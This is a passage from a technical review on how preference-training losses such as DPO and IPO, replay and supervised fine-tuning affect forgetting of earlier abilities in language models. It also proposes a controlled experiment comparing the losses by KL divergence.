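On chemistry, supervised fine-tuning retained more of the model's earlier abilities than self-distillation but learned slightly less. On bar-exam questions, self-distillation both retained and learned more. When earlier abilities were allowed to drop by at most 3 points, self-distillation gained 18.5 points on the bar exam and supervised fine-tuning gained 7.3. So tuning explains much of the forgetting that researchers had blamed on supervised training, but not all of it. *RL's Razor* also compared the best trade-offs over many hyperparameter settings and still found a gap, so careless tuning does not obviously explain its result either.

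Joshi and colleagues tested no preference loss, and they name DPO as an open case. Their result is still a reason for caution when comparing preference losses, because a shared learning rate can favour one loss for the same reason that a shared β can. Fewer tests may also be enough to check retention, since three tests covering general knowledge, maths and refusal of harmful prompts led them to the same settings as the full set of nine categories on every task.

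### A drop of 0.8 points

*Style-Debiased DPO* reports an average drop of 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 0.8 percentage points. The measurement error of 0.5 is already in percentage points, so the drop is slightly larger than the error of a single measurement. If the before and after scores each have an error of 0.5 points, and the errors are independent, their difference has an error of about 0.7 points. The true change could therefore be anything from no loss to a loss of a point or two.

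The model had already lost 6.3 points during continued pretraining on synthetic text about a set of stories. The preference stage that followed lowered its GSM8K score by another 2.0 points and its TruthfulQA score by 2.6, and raised one of its other scores by 1.0.

In the first experiment, 43,835 general preference pairs were replayed alongside 52,582 new ones, so replay made up about 45% of the data. The settings for a second experiment, on facts that change over time, also give a replay ratio of one half, but the listed pairs and training steps imply the same 43,835 replay pairs and 387,287 new ones, or about 10% replay. In that second experiment, the average score fell by 1.3 points and GSM8K by 4.4. There was less forgetting in the experiment with more replay, but the two also differ in model, data and learning rate. The replay pairs came from Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, which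 are mostly not maths problems, so they may have done little to preserve GSM8K performance in either experiment.

An appendix tracks the general benchmarks over full training runs on the stories. Three runs lost between 1.36 and 1.63 points, measured from a different baseline, while ordinary DPO at the lower of two learning rates lost 0.21. The researchers conclude that a model loses more ability the further training moves it. That would fit *RL's Razor*, but they infer the distance from changes in accuracy on the stories and report no KL divergence for these runs.

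General benchmarks can also miss damage. In the experiment on changing facts, DPO cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on facts it had just learned from 84.4% to 48.5%, while its average on the six general benchmarks rose by 0.9 points. The chosen responses were reference answers and the rejected ones were the model's own, most of which were also correct, so DPO was training the model against correct answers. The paper's method reverses the preference on such pairs and adds a penalty if the correct response that was originally rejected becomes less likely than under the reference model. Accuracy then rose to 89.0%. The preference labels caused the forgetting, and a different function of ρ would not have changed them.

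*MetaGDPO* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) also changes the data and the loss together. It keeps a few questions that the model can already answer, to help preserve earlier abilities, and trains with a DPO-like loss on groups of responses. With this method, Qwen3-8B's average over 12 benchmarks rose from 79.0% to 80.9%, whereas supervised training on a small set of hard maths problems lowered it to 70.2%. The experiment doesn't isolate how much of the difference comes from the familiar questions.

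### Training on both objectives together

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* that when preference training follows supervised fine-tuning, as it usually does, nothing in the second stage requires the model to keep what it learned in the first. They prove that training in sequence can end at a worse trade-off between the two objectives than training on both together. Their methods either alternate between the objectives or train at each step on whichever is currently doing worse.

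This resembles a mixed objective, but the supervised examples come from the earlier stage's dataset instead of from the chosen responses. It is therefore a form of replay, and it protects the abilities that dataset exercises. Abilities from pretraining that appear in neither dataset remain unprotected. The second stage does not always do harm. In *CapTrack*, instruction fine-tuning lowered Llama's instruction-following scores by 13.5%, and DPO afterwards reduced that deficit to 1.7%.

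### The missing comparison

Few studies directly compare retention across preference losses, and none of those covered here compares DPO, IPO, the hinge loss and mixed objectives after tuning each to the same gain. *Style-Debiased DPO* comes closest for DPO and IPO. After a full pass over the story data, accuracy fell from 56.2% to 54.6% with DPO and to 46.0% with IPO. The paper also states that all the preference methods it tried had similarly small effects on general abilities, but it gives no benchmark table for IPO.

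IPO's larger fall is probably due to how the loss was scaled. The code averaged log-probabilities over tokens and used β = 0.1, which makes the target very large. Both losses also used the same learning rate.

A fair experiment would start from one model and one set of pairs, and train with the sigmoid, squared and hinge losses, each with and without a supervised term. Every version would need its own search over β, learning rate and batch size, plus λ where it applies, and several random seeds. The researchers would then compare versions that had improved equally on held-out preference prompts. The retention tests should include some that require the model to write an answer, because Joshi and colleagues found most of the damage there, not in multiple-choice tests.

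Comparisons of these losses should also record KL(π_ref‖π) on both the preference prompts and prompts that exercise old skills. If all the losses fell on one curve of forgetting against KL divergence, the shape of the loss would affect forgetting only by changing how far the model moves from the reference. If the hinge loss or IPO forgot less at the same gain and the same divergence, that would be the first good evidence that the shape itself protects old skills.

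Replay needs a separate test, with the number of updates on new pairs held fixed. Otherwise, a run that draws half its data from replay trains half as much on the new preferences, and might forget less for that reason alone.
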